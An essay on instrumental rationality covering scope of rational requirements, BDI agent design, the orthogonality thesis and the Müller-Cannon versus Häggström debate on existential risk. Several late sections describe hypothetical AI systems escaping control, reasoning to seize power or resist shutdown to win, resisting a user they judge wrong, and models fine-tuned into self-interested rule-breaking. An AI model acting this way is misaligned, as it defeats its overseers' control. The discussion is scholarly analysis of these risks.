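### Narrow and wide scope

Philosophers disagree about how much of the requirement the word "requires" governs. Let I(E) stand for "the agent intends to E", B for "the agent believes that it will E only if it now intends to M", and R for "rationality requires that". On the narrow-scope reading, R governs only the intention to take the means:

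$$\big(I(E) \land B\big) \rightarrow R\big(I(M)\big)$$

If the agent has the end and the belief, then rationality requires it to intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, R governs the whole conditional:

$$R\big((I(E) \land B) \rightarrow I(M)\big)$$

Rationality prohibits the agent from having the end and the belief without intending the means. The agent can comply by giving up the end, giving up the belief, or forming the intention.

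The difference matters most obviously when the end is a bad one. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, it follows that rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend it. He would then have given himself an obligation to intend a murder simply by intending to stay in power. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and most regard it as unacceptable.

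John Broome answers by reading the requirement with wide scope. The ruler ought to give up his end, revise his belief, or intend the killing. He can satisfy the requirement by abdicating, so it doesn't follow that he ought to intend the killing. Broome noticed the same problem in reasoning about beliefs. If believing something gave a person reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would justify itself, because every proposition entails itself.

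Defenders of narrow scope can reply by denying that people always ought to do what rationality requires, in which case the ruler's requirement carries no authority. They can also object that wide scope treats the three ways of restoring consistency as equally good, although abandoning a belief merely because one hasn't acted on it is plainly worse than the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many wide-scopers answer that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which others. That seems right, because the ban on wishful thinking holds whether or not the thinker has an end to pursue.

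A more serious problem concerns agents that can't change their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* supposes that the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his intention to stay in power or his belief about what it takes. He can then comply only by intending the killing. If we also accept that someone who ought to do a thing ought to take any means necessary for doing it, it follows that the ruler ought to intend the killing. The case is less far-fetched for machines than for people, since a designer could build a booking program that can't drop the goal of a 9:00 arrival. If the only ticket left had to be bought with a stolen card, the program could be coherent only by intending to use that card.

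Wide-scopers can reject the added principle by appealing to the case of Professor Procrastinate. He ought to review a book, which requires first accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, and the journal would do better to ask someone else. Perhaps, then, he ought not to accept, even though accepting is necessary for something he ought to do. The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter points out a problem with this verdict. If Procrastinate ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline, he can't do everything he ought to do.

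### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Bratman has a different reply to the problem of the trapped ruler, based on his account of why coherence matters. He holds that people have a reason to govern their own lives, and that coherence is part of self-government. A ruler who can't give up his end isn't governing himself in that part of his life. He therefore has no reason to be coherent there, so coherence gives him no reason to intend the killing. John Brunero objects that the ruler may not know he is trapped. He might weigh abdication carefully, decide against it, and settle on the killing. That looks like self-government, so on Bratman's account he would have a reason to be coherent, and with it the unwelcome reason to intend the killing.

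Cognitivists try to explain the requirement by locating an incoherent agent's fault in its beliefs, without appealing to a special reason for having coherent intentions. On the strongest version, intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. The booking program would then believe that it will get the user to Berlin, and that it will do so only if it intends to book the train. These beliefs imply that it intends to book the train, which is false. Bratman's counterexample is a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home but knows that he tends to ride on autopilot. He doesn't believe that he will stop, yet he could still be incoherent if he made no plan to turn off at the right street.

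R. Jay Wallace's version survives this objection, because it assumes only that people who intend something believe it to be possible. An incoherent agent that is aware of its own intentions and beliefs then believes that success is possible and also holds beliefs that imply it isn't. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Raz replies that this contradiction is a symptom of the agent's irrationality, not the source. People who wrongly believe that a project is possible may waste a great deal of effort on it, but the incoherent agent takes no steps, so its false belief does it no harm. An account of its irrationality has to explain why it takes no steps.

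Niko Kolodny doubts that there is any reason to be coherent as such. He has defended a version of the proposal that an incoherent agent always fails to respond to some other reason. One argument for it appeals to the agent's evidence. Suppose the program doesn't intend to book the train, and its evidence supports the belief that the trip will fail unless it intends to. Then continuing to intend the trip is pointless, and the program would do better to drop the trip or book the train.

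Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence *seems* to call for correction. He answers that telling people they are being irrational draws their attention to what they already believe they have reason to do. A case from the encyclopedia challenges this answer. A woman intends to kill her boss, believes that to do so she must poison the office coffee, and knows that she ought to give up the whole idea. Instead she comes to intend to poison the coffee. This goes against both her reasons and her own judgement about them, yet it satisfies some requirement that she was violating before. Her beliefs about her reasons can't be the source of that requirement.

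Raz goes further than Kolodny and denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. He also holds a value-based theory of reasons, on which a mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to feed her two-year-old, and therefore a reason to buy food. On the same theory, a would-be murderer has no reason to buy poison, even though it would serve his end.

The remaining case is the person who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer, and cheerfully says she never will. Raz thinks her capacity to respond to what she takes to be reasons is malfunctioning. The same kind of malfunction can affect whether people adopt ends as well as whether they take the means to them. Weakness of will can keep a teacher who cares about teaching well from commenting on essays, and it can also keep him from caring about teaching well when he believes he should. Chronic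 dithering can do the same.

Raz also argues against the view, which Broome held in his earlier work, that people ought to be coherent. If the ruler has a reason either to drop his end or to intend the killing, he has a reason to do each, because each would satisfy it, and so he has some reason to intend the killing. Broome answered with the example of hunger, which seems to give nobody a reason to die, even though dying would end it. Raz accepts that there is such a reason and says that it sounds absurd only because stronger reasons overwhelm it. But Broome could then say the same about the ruler's reason to intend the killing, so the argument favors neither of them.

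The standard objection to Raz's own account is that when we say an agent is malfunctioning, we only assess it, as an optician assesses eyesight, whereas when we call a person irrational, we ask them to change something. This is a real difficulty for people but matters less for a machine. An engineer who finds the booking program in an incoherent state can treat that as a sign of a fault and trace the cause, without first deciding whether the program had a reason to book.

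### Actions that take time

All these accounts look at an agent's attitudes at a moment. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, argues that the theory should instead start from intentional actions, which take time. His account of instrumental reasoning has only two parts. An agent pursues the means because she is pursuing the end, as when someone makes batter because she is making a cake, and she must not pursue ends that can't be realised together. Most ends are also indeterminate, in that the agent hasn't settled in advance everything that would count as achieving them. A person who starts writing a book, for example, has not fixed how good or how long it must be, or when she must finish.

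Tenenbaum's central example is a baker who whips the eggs and then stops to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of listening won't affect the cake, and he would rather keep listening. The same is true a millisecond later. If he always follows his preference, there will be no cake. Yet there is no last millisecond at which he can stop listening and still bake an acceptable cake, or if there is, he cannot know which it is. Tenenbaum concludes that an agent with such an end is permitted to act against its momentary preference and must sometimes do so, though not at any particular moment. The agent can therefore act irrationally over an hour even if it acted rationally at every moment of that hour.

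This is why the theory suits long tasks. Suppose a software agent has a month to write a manual. On any given morning, it could answer email instead without endangering the manual. A reviewer who checked its choices one at a time might therefore find no fault in any of them, even if the agent never finished the manual. To detect the failure, the reviewer has to look at the whole month. Tenenbaum advises agents that manage long tasks badly to adopt intermediate policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week. Strict policies are easier to keep track of, but they rule out other worthwhile activities.

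A decision theorist will say that there must be a best moment to switch off the radio, even if it is hard to find. Tenenbaum answers with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A scientist fits someone with a device that gives permanent electric shocks, and pays her $100,000 each time she turns it up by one setting. She can barely tell adjacent settings apart, so each step looks worth taking, but the highest settings are agony and she would give back all the money to escape them. If there is a last permissible setting, the next step is irrational. But suppose a second person has a bad back that already causes exactly the pain of that setting, and a company offers her $100,000, once, to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain by the same imperceptible amount. Surely she may accept. Tenenbaum can explain the difference, since only the series of offers threatens the goal of living without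 much pain. A decision theorist might answer that the series changes which later choices the person will face, but must still defend an exact cut-off. It is hard to see what would fix one for a goal as loose as "a reasonably comfortable life".

Tenenbaum also thinks that instrumental rationality requires more than coherence. He imagines two cowards on a quest for the Holy Grail who learn that a murderous rabbit guards the road. One keeps the quest as his end but never gets past the rabbit, which is incoherent. The other decides she never wanted the Grail and goes home. She drops her end whenever danger appears, which restores coherence, as a wide-scope requirement allows, but her cowardice makes her bad at pursuing ends in general.

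The theory is weaker on risk. When Tenenbaum realised during the pandemic that he didn't know whether he could fly to Rio, travelling there was no longer an action open to him, and he could only *try* to get there. He derives from the structure of trying the principle that, other things being equal, a rational agent picks the attempt more likely to succeed. That doesn't settle whether to pay 80 more for the flight to Berlin that is seven percentage points more reliable. The traveller needs a further preference about how to balance price and reliability, and expected utility theory then determines exactly which flight to choose, which Tenenbaum's basic principles can't do.

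### Plans in machines

Bratman's philosophy of action was, unusually, also used as a blueprint for software. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) begins with a gap between two research traditions. AI planners searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal, while decision theorists took the options as given and weighed them. A working agent has to do both while the world keeps changing, so the facts it started from may no longer hold by the time it has finished calculating.

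Their design, later known as IRMA, stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, the intentions that make up its current plans, and a library of recipes for action. One process proposes ways of filling in the current plans, and another proposes options when something in the environment changes. A filter then rejects proposals that are incompatible with existing plans. The agent weighs the pros and cons of only the remaining proposals, a step that takes more computation. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, observes that for this purpose it hardly matters whether intentions are combinations of beliefs and desires, as some philosophers maintain. Intentions do a different job in the machine, which is enough to justify storing them separately.

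Means-end coherence becomes an engineering requirement in this design. An agent's plans start out partial. It may decide to buy a book today but leave open which route to take and how to pay. It can fill in these details whenever convenient, but must reason about means once further delay would leave the plan without a step it needs. The design therefore builds in the "now" of the philosophers' definition. Partial plans also leave room for other projects. Spending all its cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not necessarily with a plan to buy it.

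Suppose the booking program has settled on the night train, though tickets don't go on sale until tomorrow. From then on it ignores flights, declines a late dinner invitation on the user's behalf, and works on choosing a berth and a taxi to the station. A program that recomputed the best act at every step would compare all the flights again whenever a fare changed. Bratman and colleagues grant that this may be a plausible model for an agent with unlimited resources, but each comparison takes a real agent time.

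A program that never reconsidered its plan would be even worse. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the program considers an option even though it is incompatible with its plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and has set out with a new picture tube to fix a faulty screen. On arrival she finds that someone has turned the contrast down. This triggers the override, and she reconsiders and turns the contrast up, which saves an expensive tube. In another version she finds that the old tube is repairable and, after long deliberation, concludes that repair is slightly better, but the gain is too small to justify the deliberation. In a third she finds a spare tube on the premises that is slightly better than her own and doesn't stop to compare them. Whether that was a mistake depends on what else the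 comparison would have kept her from doing.

The Berlin figures show the trade-off. The train scores 780, and the flight scores 970 minus its fare. Suppose that reconsidering takes time worth 8 points, and that the program does so only when a fare falls by at least half. If the flight drops from 200 to 185, it scores 785, and the program is right to ignore it because the gain of 5 is less than the 8 points lost by reconsidering. If the fare drops to 100, the program reconsiders and comes out 82 ahead. But if it drops to 160, the program sticks with the train and misses a net gain of 22. Lowering the threshold to a fifth would catch that case, but the program would then also reconsider when a 300-point flight fell to 240, and it would waste 8 points because that flight scores only 730. Bratman and colleagues stress that no setting avoids both kinds of error.

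Judged this way, a policy of sticking to plans is another program whose expected utility on a given machine can be high or low, which is the standard Russell and Subramanian proposed. The two traditions are therefore less opposed in engineering than in philosophy. The engineering case gives a designer good reason to build an agent *disposed* to follow through on its plans, but it doesn't show that the agent has a reason to follow through every time. When the flight drops to 160, the agent would do better not to.

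Other researchers turned the idea into a family of belief-desire-intention, or BDI, architectures. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave these architectures a formal logic in which each moment branches into several possible futures and intention has equal status with belief and desire. They recount that Cohen and Levesque had earlier defined intentions through an agent's beliefs and goals over time. Cohen and Levesque's "fanatically" committed agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, so a program committed in this way to taking the night train would ignore the offer of a free flight. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) set out to connect the logic with decision theory and with working systems, which had developed largely separately from the logic.

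The override remains the hardest part of the design. Cariani notes that it has to take much less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything, and that it can't predict the results of deliberation perfectly, or deliberation would be redundant. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough on a single dimension that the agent can check with almost no effort. For the booking program, price is such a dimension. A half-price flight would trigger reconsideration, while a flight that was slightly cheaper, faster and more reliable than expected would not, even if the three improvements together made it the better choice.

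## Whether an agent must also be able to judge its ends

A booking program that revises its plan when fares fall is still reasoning about means. It may swap the night train for a half-price flight, but it does not evaluate whether its user should go to Berlin. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent lacks something rationality requires. Supporters of the Humean thesis hold that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. Their opponents reply that nobody could be required to take the means to an end unless there could also be reasons for or against the end itself.

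### What the Humean thesis claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the thesis in several ways. On one reading, an agent's intentions can be incoherent only by leaving out the means to its ends. This is hard to accept, because a person who knowingly intends to spend Friday evening in both Berlin and Hamburg is also incoherent, as is someone who refuses to intend what she believes she ought to do. On another reading, reasons only ever pass from ends to means. This claim is self-defeating, because if no end had a reason of its own, there would be no reasons to pass on, and nobody would have a reason to do anything.

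On a more plausible version, the reason for any action is that it will help to bring about some outcome. A mourner who stands in silence out of respect for the dead may be a counterexample, because she need not be trying to bring anything about. On another version, all deliberation is about means, so an agent has nothing to work out about its ultimate ends except what it in fact wants. The desire-based theory of reasons implies both versions. If that theory is true, it makes no sense to ask whether a person's strongest desires are worth satisfying. If the same holds for machines, a program can look up its utility function but can't sensibly ask whether the function is a good one.

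One argument for giving means-reasoning this special place adapts a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. In Carroll's story, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument, and every further premise that Achilles offers, but never draws the conclusion. Someone might similarly have ends but never take the means to them. Giving her the further end of doing what instrumental rationality requires wouldn't help, because she wouldn't take the means to that either. The philosopher James Dreier infers that only instrumentally rational people can be receptive to reasons, and that all ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a person may need a disposition to take means before any reason can move her and still have reasons that don't depend on her desires.

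### Korsgaard's argument

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), Korsgaard (2008) argues that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires some ends. She starts from the idea that a principle can guide people only if they could break it. She reads Hume as holding that a person's end is what he wants most, and that what he does is the measure of what he wants most. On this reading, a man with toothache who stays away from the dentist wanted something else more, so he hasn't failed to take the means to his end. Since nobody ever fails to do so, "Take the means to your ends" would describe people's behaviour without guiding it.

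A Humean has to distinguish a person's ends from what he actually pursues, or the person could never fail to pursue his ends. Korsgaard sees two ways to do this. If his ends are what he has *reason* to want, then reason applies to ends as well as means. If they are what he *really* wants, the Humean must add that he ought to pursue what he really wants even when something else tempts him. Korsgaard thinks this requirement also goes beyond instrumental rationality, because no fact about means could justify it.

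Korsgaard's own account, on which willing an end commits a person to the means, allows for failure because she treats willing as giving oneself a law, and people can break their own laws. But she also holds that a person who wills an end must see something good in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Wallace's objection that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and can still be rational or irrational about the means. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, also credits rational agents with a special capacity for choice, but he sees it as an advantage that his approach can make sense of mere cleverness. Korsgaard also argues that someone who *always* gives in to timidity or idleness has no will of her own. This gives people a reason to avoid chronic failure, but not to take the means on every occasion.

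Korsgaard's *The Myth of Egoism* (1999) distinguishes instrumental rationality from satisfying one's desires as far as possible, which some economists and philosophers treat as the same thing. The instrumental principle requires people to take the means to their ends, but it doesn't require them to maximize their overall satisfaction. Maximizing may involve sacrificing a particular desire, such as an addict's desire for heroin, and the principle doesn't require him to prefer greater overall satisfaction to the drug. Some reply that he doesn't "really" want the heroin, but in the ordinary sense he plainly does, so their reply must rest on an unstated view about what he ought to want.

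A decision theorist can answer that a utility function ranks whole outcomes, after the agent has settled any conflict between its desires. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the theory starts from a finished ranking and does not help the agent reach one.

### Humean replies

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, agrees that a theory on which nobody can go wrong gives no guidance. He blames the assumption that choices *define* preferences. In his example, Arnold pays a dollar to enter a spa's jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the pool, and a fourth to get back into the jacuzzi. An observer who looked only at behaviour couldn't tell Arnold from the victim of a money pump, yet Arnold has done nothing irrational. Nor could the observer rule out that the victim likes owning each item for a while.

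Without that assumption, a Humean can find plenty of mistakes. Hubin describes Amelia, who above all wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace because she believes harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing. But only standing up to her mother would work, so Amelia should pursue something other than harmony. She may even have an instrumental reason to give up an ultimate end. If the relationship is hopeless and her efforts crowd out everything else she values, she would do better to stop caring about it. But the Humean can't call an ultimate end irrational in itself, and Hubin says critics who demand this are assuming his theory is false.

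The remaining problem is how an end can give anyone a reason to take the means if there is no reason for the end. Hubin answers with an analogy from law. A parking rule is valid because a council made it under powers from a statute, and the statute is valid because a legislature passed it correctly. The chain stops at a basic rule for recognising law, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held to be neither valid nor invalid. Society simply accepts this rule, and "legally valid" means conforming to it. Hart compared it to the standard metre bar in Paris, which was used to check other measurements but could not itself be checked. Hubin likewise treats an agent's ultimate ends as facts about its psychology that are neither advisable nor inadvisable. An action is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to those ends.

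This makes "rational" weak praise. Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense.

Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, is willing to accept Korsgaard's claim that a norm about means would require norms about ends, but he argues that because reason commands no ends, it doesn't command means either. He considers several versions of the norm. "Take the necessary means to whatever you desire" would require a husband who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring to steal one if there were no other way to get it. Adding "or stop desiring it" would let him give up the desire instead. But someone who values world peace, and believes that only slaughtering half the world's population could achieve it, would then have to carry out the slaughter or stop valuing peace. Finlay therefore considers what people *will* instead of what they desire. However,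 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as a defender of the view that nobody can will an end without willing the means, and a rule that nobody can break fails his test for being a norm.

Some Kantians also hold that an agent can reason about means without being able to judge its ends. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, for example, presents its case as a defence of Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives.

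Hubin's reply succeeds within its limits. Korsgaard wants to know why anyone is bound to take the means to their ends, and Hubin doesn't claim that they are bound in her sense. He keeps a standard for judging whether an agent's actions serve its ends, which an observer can apply without approving of those ends. AI designers need only this standard to say that one planner is better than another.

### The orthogonality thesis

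Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which relies on the same standard, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, chess programs differ enormously in strength but share a goal, and a very intelligent machine might have counting grains of sand or making paperclips as its only final goal. Müller and Cannon take "more or less" to exclude paradoxical goals, such as becoming less intelligent. The words "in principle" limit the thesis to what is possible, so it does not predict what engineers are likely to build.

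Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is plausible because he equates intelligence with instrumental reasoning, which a system can use to pursue any goal. If intelligence included good judgement about ends, the most intelligent agents could not have foolish ends, and the thesis would be false.

Recent restatements keep the narrower definition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the thesis and uses "wisdom" only for asking whether a goal is worth optimising. It proposes a separate layer of the system for this, but concedes that researchers have benchmarks for intelligence but only individual cases as evidence of wisdom.

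### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon argue that the narrow definition undermines a standard argument for existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

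They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People expect to lose control of a superintelligence because it would far exceed human performance in virtually every field. This is general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal without reflecting on it. Since the premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow. Even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, the second premise would hold for only part of what a superintelligence can do.

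To repair the argument, one has to use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Suppose that both premises concern general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so a machine that surpassed them in every field should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon think that even someone brought up to maximise paperclips could come to reject that goal. A defender of orthogonality would have to say that intelligent agents can't or wouldn't reflect on their goals, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revision. Müller and Cannon reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision.

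Suppose that both premises concern instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any human but endangers nobody, because it represents nothing beyond the board. The chess machine in stories about existential risk also reasons about the world outside the game. It works out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it would win more reliably if it controlled the electricity supply. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that can widen its view like the general seems to have general intelligence, so it should presumably be able to question its goal too. They imagine a Go program that can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but can't work out that some things matter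 more than winning at Go, and this limit looks arbitrary to them.

Müller and Cannon also consider adding the assumption that no goal is better than any other, so reflection has nothing to discover. But those who warn of extinction would then have to admit that it is bad only by their own standards, and according to Müller and Cannon, they neither state nor defend this view. Alternatively, the machine might realise that its goal is wrong but have no motivation to change it. Müller and Cannon grant that this is possible and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. They overlook the important case, which is that a machine without *moral* motivation may still be strongly motivated to make paperclips.

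### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers each of the four suggestions. He argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because humans can and it would surpass them. It would act on any goals it revised, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. Häggström isn't sure how often it would reflect, and thinks this may depend on its design. His main claim is that reflection would rarely lead it to revise its final goals, because it could only judge alternatives by the goals it already has. For example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips would compare that goal with preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips each would produce, and would nearly always keep its current goal.

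He also argues that all intelligence is instrumental, since he can't think of any aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. He uses this to explain the two kinds of thought about Go. A superintelligence could *consider* any idea that humans can, but it would be better than humans at rejecting false ones, such as the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false in its terms. If one rephrased the statement so that it didn't depend on the agent's goal, for example as "killing all humans would violate more of the Ten Commandments", the agent could agree and still not care.

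Häggström concedes that most of this reasoning fails if three disputed claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order." If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would probably give up its goal.

Häggström also admits that part of his case is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this never had the goal of maximising paperclips, only of making them until it found something worthier. This answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which they might not be if the Tall Order is true.

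Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine's goals changing over time until they settle. They could settle almost anywhere if orthogonality is true, but in only one place if the Tall Order is true. In an intermediate case, there would be a few such places, and designers would need to work out which are good and start the machine's goals close enough to a good one.

Uncertainty about the Tall Order reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Let q be the probability that the Tall Order is true, r the probability of catastrophe if it is false, and s the probability of catastrophe if it is true. The total risk is

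$$(1-q)\,r + q\,s$$

If r is 20% and q is 50%, the risk is at least 10%. The risk could be higher because s is not necessarily zero. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a machine that discovers that morality consists in maximising pleasure. The machine would have a strong moral reason to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

### Which steps survive

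Müller and Cannon are right that the usual definitions give "intelligence" two meanings. But the argument for existential risk requires only that a generally intelligent machine, even one able to reflect on its goals, might have a dangerous final goal, keep it long enough to act on it, and escape control. Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, but Bostrom states the thesis without mentioning which thoughts an agent can have. Their evidence about humans is also too weak, because although people do revise their goals, some intelligent people have pursued cruel ones all their lives.

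Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental has a different weakness, which is that no behaviour could refute it. When a machine changes its goal after reflecting, he can say that it had a more complicated goal all along. We therefore can't use the claim to predict whether capable machines will revise their goals. His argument that a machine would judge every goal by its current one is more informative, but it assumes that the machine has a single clear goal. Häggström himself doubts that humans have final goals of this kind, and a language model's goal may be spread over its training and its prompt.

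It remains possible for an agent to be very good at choosing means and have terrible ends. How likely this is for a particular machine depends on how people build it.

### Machines that respond to reasons

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) propose building machines that reason about what their ends should be. They begin with Russell's criticism of the standard model. He argues that its main difficulty, which he calls the King Midas problem, is that people can't specify an objective precisely enough to rule out every harmful way of achieving it. He would instead build machines that remain uncertain about people's objectives and so have a reason to ask for guidance and let people switch them off.

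Wright and Sparks welcome this but think Russell should have gone further. His machine works out its ends by learning what people want, and people sometimes want bad things. If the user is going to Berlin to defraud a pension fund, a program that only learns her wishes will help her do it. Wright and Sparks want machines to respond to normative reasons, which are considerations that really count for or against adopting an end. They wouldn't call a machine intelligent if it pursued pointless ends, however efficiently. They also think their approach explains why a machine should be uncertain about its ends, whereas Russell's account adds the uncertainty ad hoc. They don't claim that machines can be autonomous in Kant's sense, which requires a kind of freedom that machines may never have.

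Redefining "intelligent" doesn't make anyone safer, because a machine that didn't meet the new definition could be just as powerful. The proposal also makes control harder in one respect. Russell's machine consults its user because she knows her own preferences better than it does. But she may not know better than the machine which ends are worth pursuing, so a machine that is uncertain about which ends are worth pursuing has less reason to consult her. If it is confident that she is wrong, it may have a reason to resist her. Designers would also have to decide what the machine should treat as a reason, and a Humean could say that they had merely given it a more complicated final goal.

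*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) offers a more detailed design, although it deals with reasons for actions more than with final goals. It represents reasons in a formal logic and ranks them by priority, so a stronger reason can override a weaker one without deleting it. In a booking program built this way, the user's request could be a reason to buy the ticket, and the planned fraud a stronger reason not to. If no fraud were planned, the program would buy the ticket. An engineer can check the system's judgements more easily by seeing which reasons it weighed, and can correct it case by case. However, the system still depends on people to provide the right corrections.

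### Whether language models can assess or revise ends

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. What an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence has values built into it, and language models also learn knowledge and values together. On this view, the paperclip story is highly unrealistic. But further training can still separate a model's knowledge from its values. In *Follow the Norm* (2026), researchers fine-tuned language models on examples of rule-breaking, and the models began to justify their behaviour by self-interest. The effect was weaker in a Qwen model, where about 70% of the justifications remained moral under neutral prompts. The rule-breaking models also gave the most explicit and consistent accounts of how their actions followed from their rules. So a model can reason fluently about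 norms and still follow bad ones, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

An agent can have ends without being able to judge them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons. A model has to keep track of users' reasons to deal with demanding users, and if it can respond to their reasons, perhaps it can respond to its own. This doesn't require superior intelligence or perfect judgement. The paper also points out that a model can analyse a problem deeply in text and remain passive. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues instead that systems based on optimisation can't respond to norms.

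Most of the relevant experiments measure the values that models express, which are often unstable. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tested five small open models on everyday dilemmas. The values implied by their short decisions correlated poorly with those in their long answers, and the match varied with the number of arguments requested. Alignment training improved the match. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) made moral dilemmas harder over five steps and compared how the models ranked on each value at each step. The rankings for liberty hardly changed between neighbouring steps (correlations of at least 0.93), but those for fairness changed much more (0.25 to 0.58).

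*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in basic inferences, such as the valid inference that an action is permitted if it is obligatory. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable, so they may make fewer of these errors.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) concludes that a model's values are a probability distribution, not a fixed point. It writes the values that a model expresses as

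$$\mathbf{v} = C(P, E)$$

where P stands for the tendencies stored in the model's weights, E for the context and C for the course of its reasoning. This helps to explain why the same model can give very different answers on different occasions.

A change in expressed values isn't necessarily a response to reasons. An ends-rational agent would change its ends for good reasons and keep them when merely pressured. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested something close to the ability to resist pressure by measuring how often models switched to an opposing group's answer under several kinds of pressure, including an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and give that answer. Among models with similar final preferences, those with different preferences after the first stage of training differed in how easily prompts and similar interventions could make them switch.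 An instruction to switch gives no argument for the other view, so a model can obey it without reconsidering anything.

Developers also revise models' values through training. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares this process to a method in moral philosophy in which people adjust their principles, their judgements about cases and their background theories until they fit together. Developers have a model generate, criticise and revise answers, then train it on the results. They also search for harmful behaviour and may change the written principles in response. A model can supply some of the criticism, but its developers decide whether to use it. Researchers could test whether a model can revise an end itself by giving it a good reason to abandon a goal in one trial and an equally forceful but irrelevant reason in another, then comparing what it does.

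## The criticism of instrumental reason in social theory

Philosophers who ask whether a rational agent must be able to judge its ends usually have a single agent in mind. Social theorists ask a similar question about companies, ministries and whole societies. They usually call an institution's reasoning "instrumental" as a criticism, meaning that its members have stopped asking whether their targets are worth pursuing. The sociologist Max Weber, whose vocabulary they inherited, used the term only to describe conduct.

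### Weber's types of action

Weber (1947) sorts action into four types in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a posthumous translation. Traditional action follows long habit, and affectual action expresses an emotion, such as a desire for revenge. The other two types are rational. A person's action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when she weighs the end, the means and the secondary results. It is value-rational (*wertrational*) when she acts from a conscious belief that some form of behaviour has absolute value, whatever its chances of success. Weber's examples are people who do what duty, honour, loyalty or a religious call seems to require, regardless of any harm to themselves.

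A traveller is instrumentally rational if she compares the night train and the flight by price, reliability and lost sleep, and also asks whether the meeting is worth a night away from home. She is value-rational if she refuses to fly because she thinks flying is wrong, and would rather miss the meeting. She can still look for the fastest train, but *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics* (Weintraub and Soares, 2005) explains that value-rational action tends to prescribe or forbid particular means, whereas purely instrumental action allows any means that works. Weber adds that value-rational action always looks irrational to someone who weighs consequences, and the more unconditional the value, the more irrational it looks. He thought that most real conduct mixes the types.

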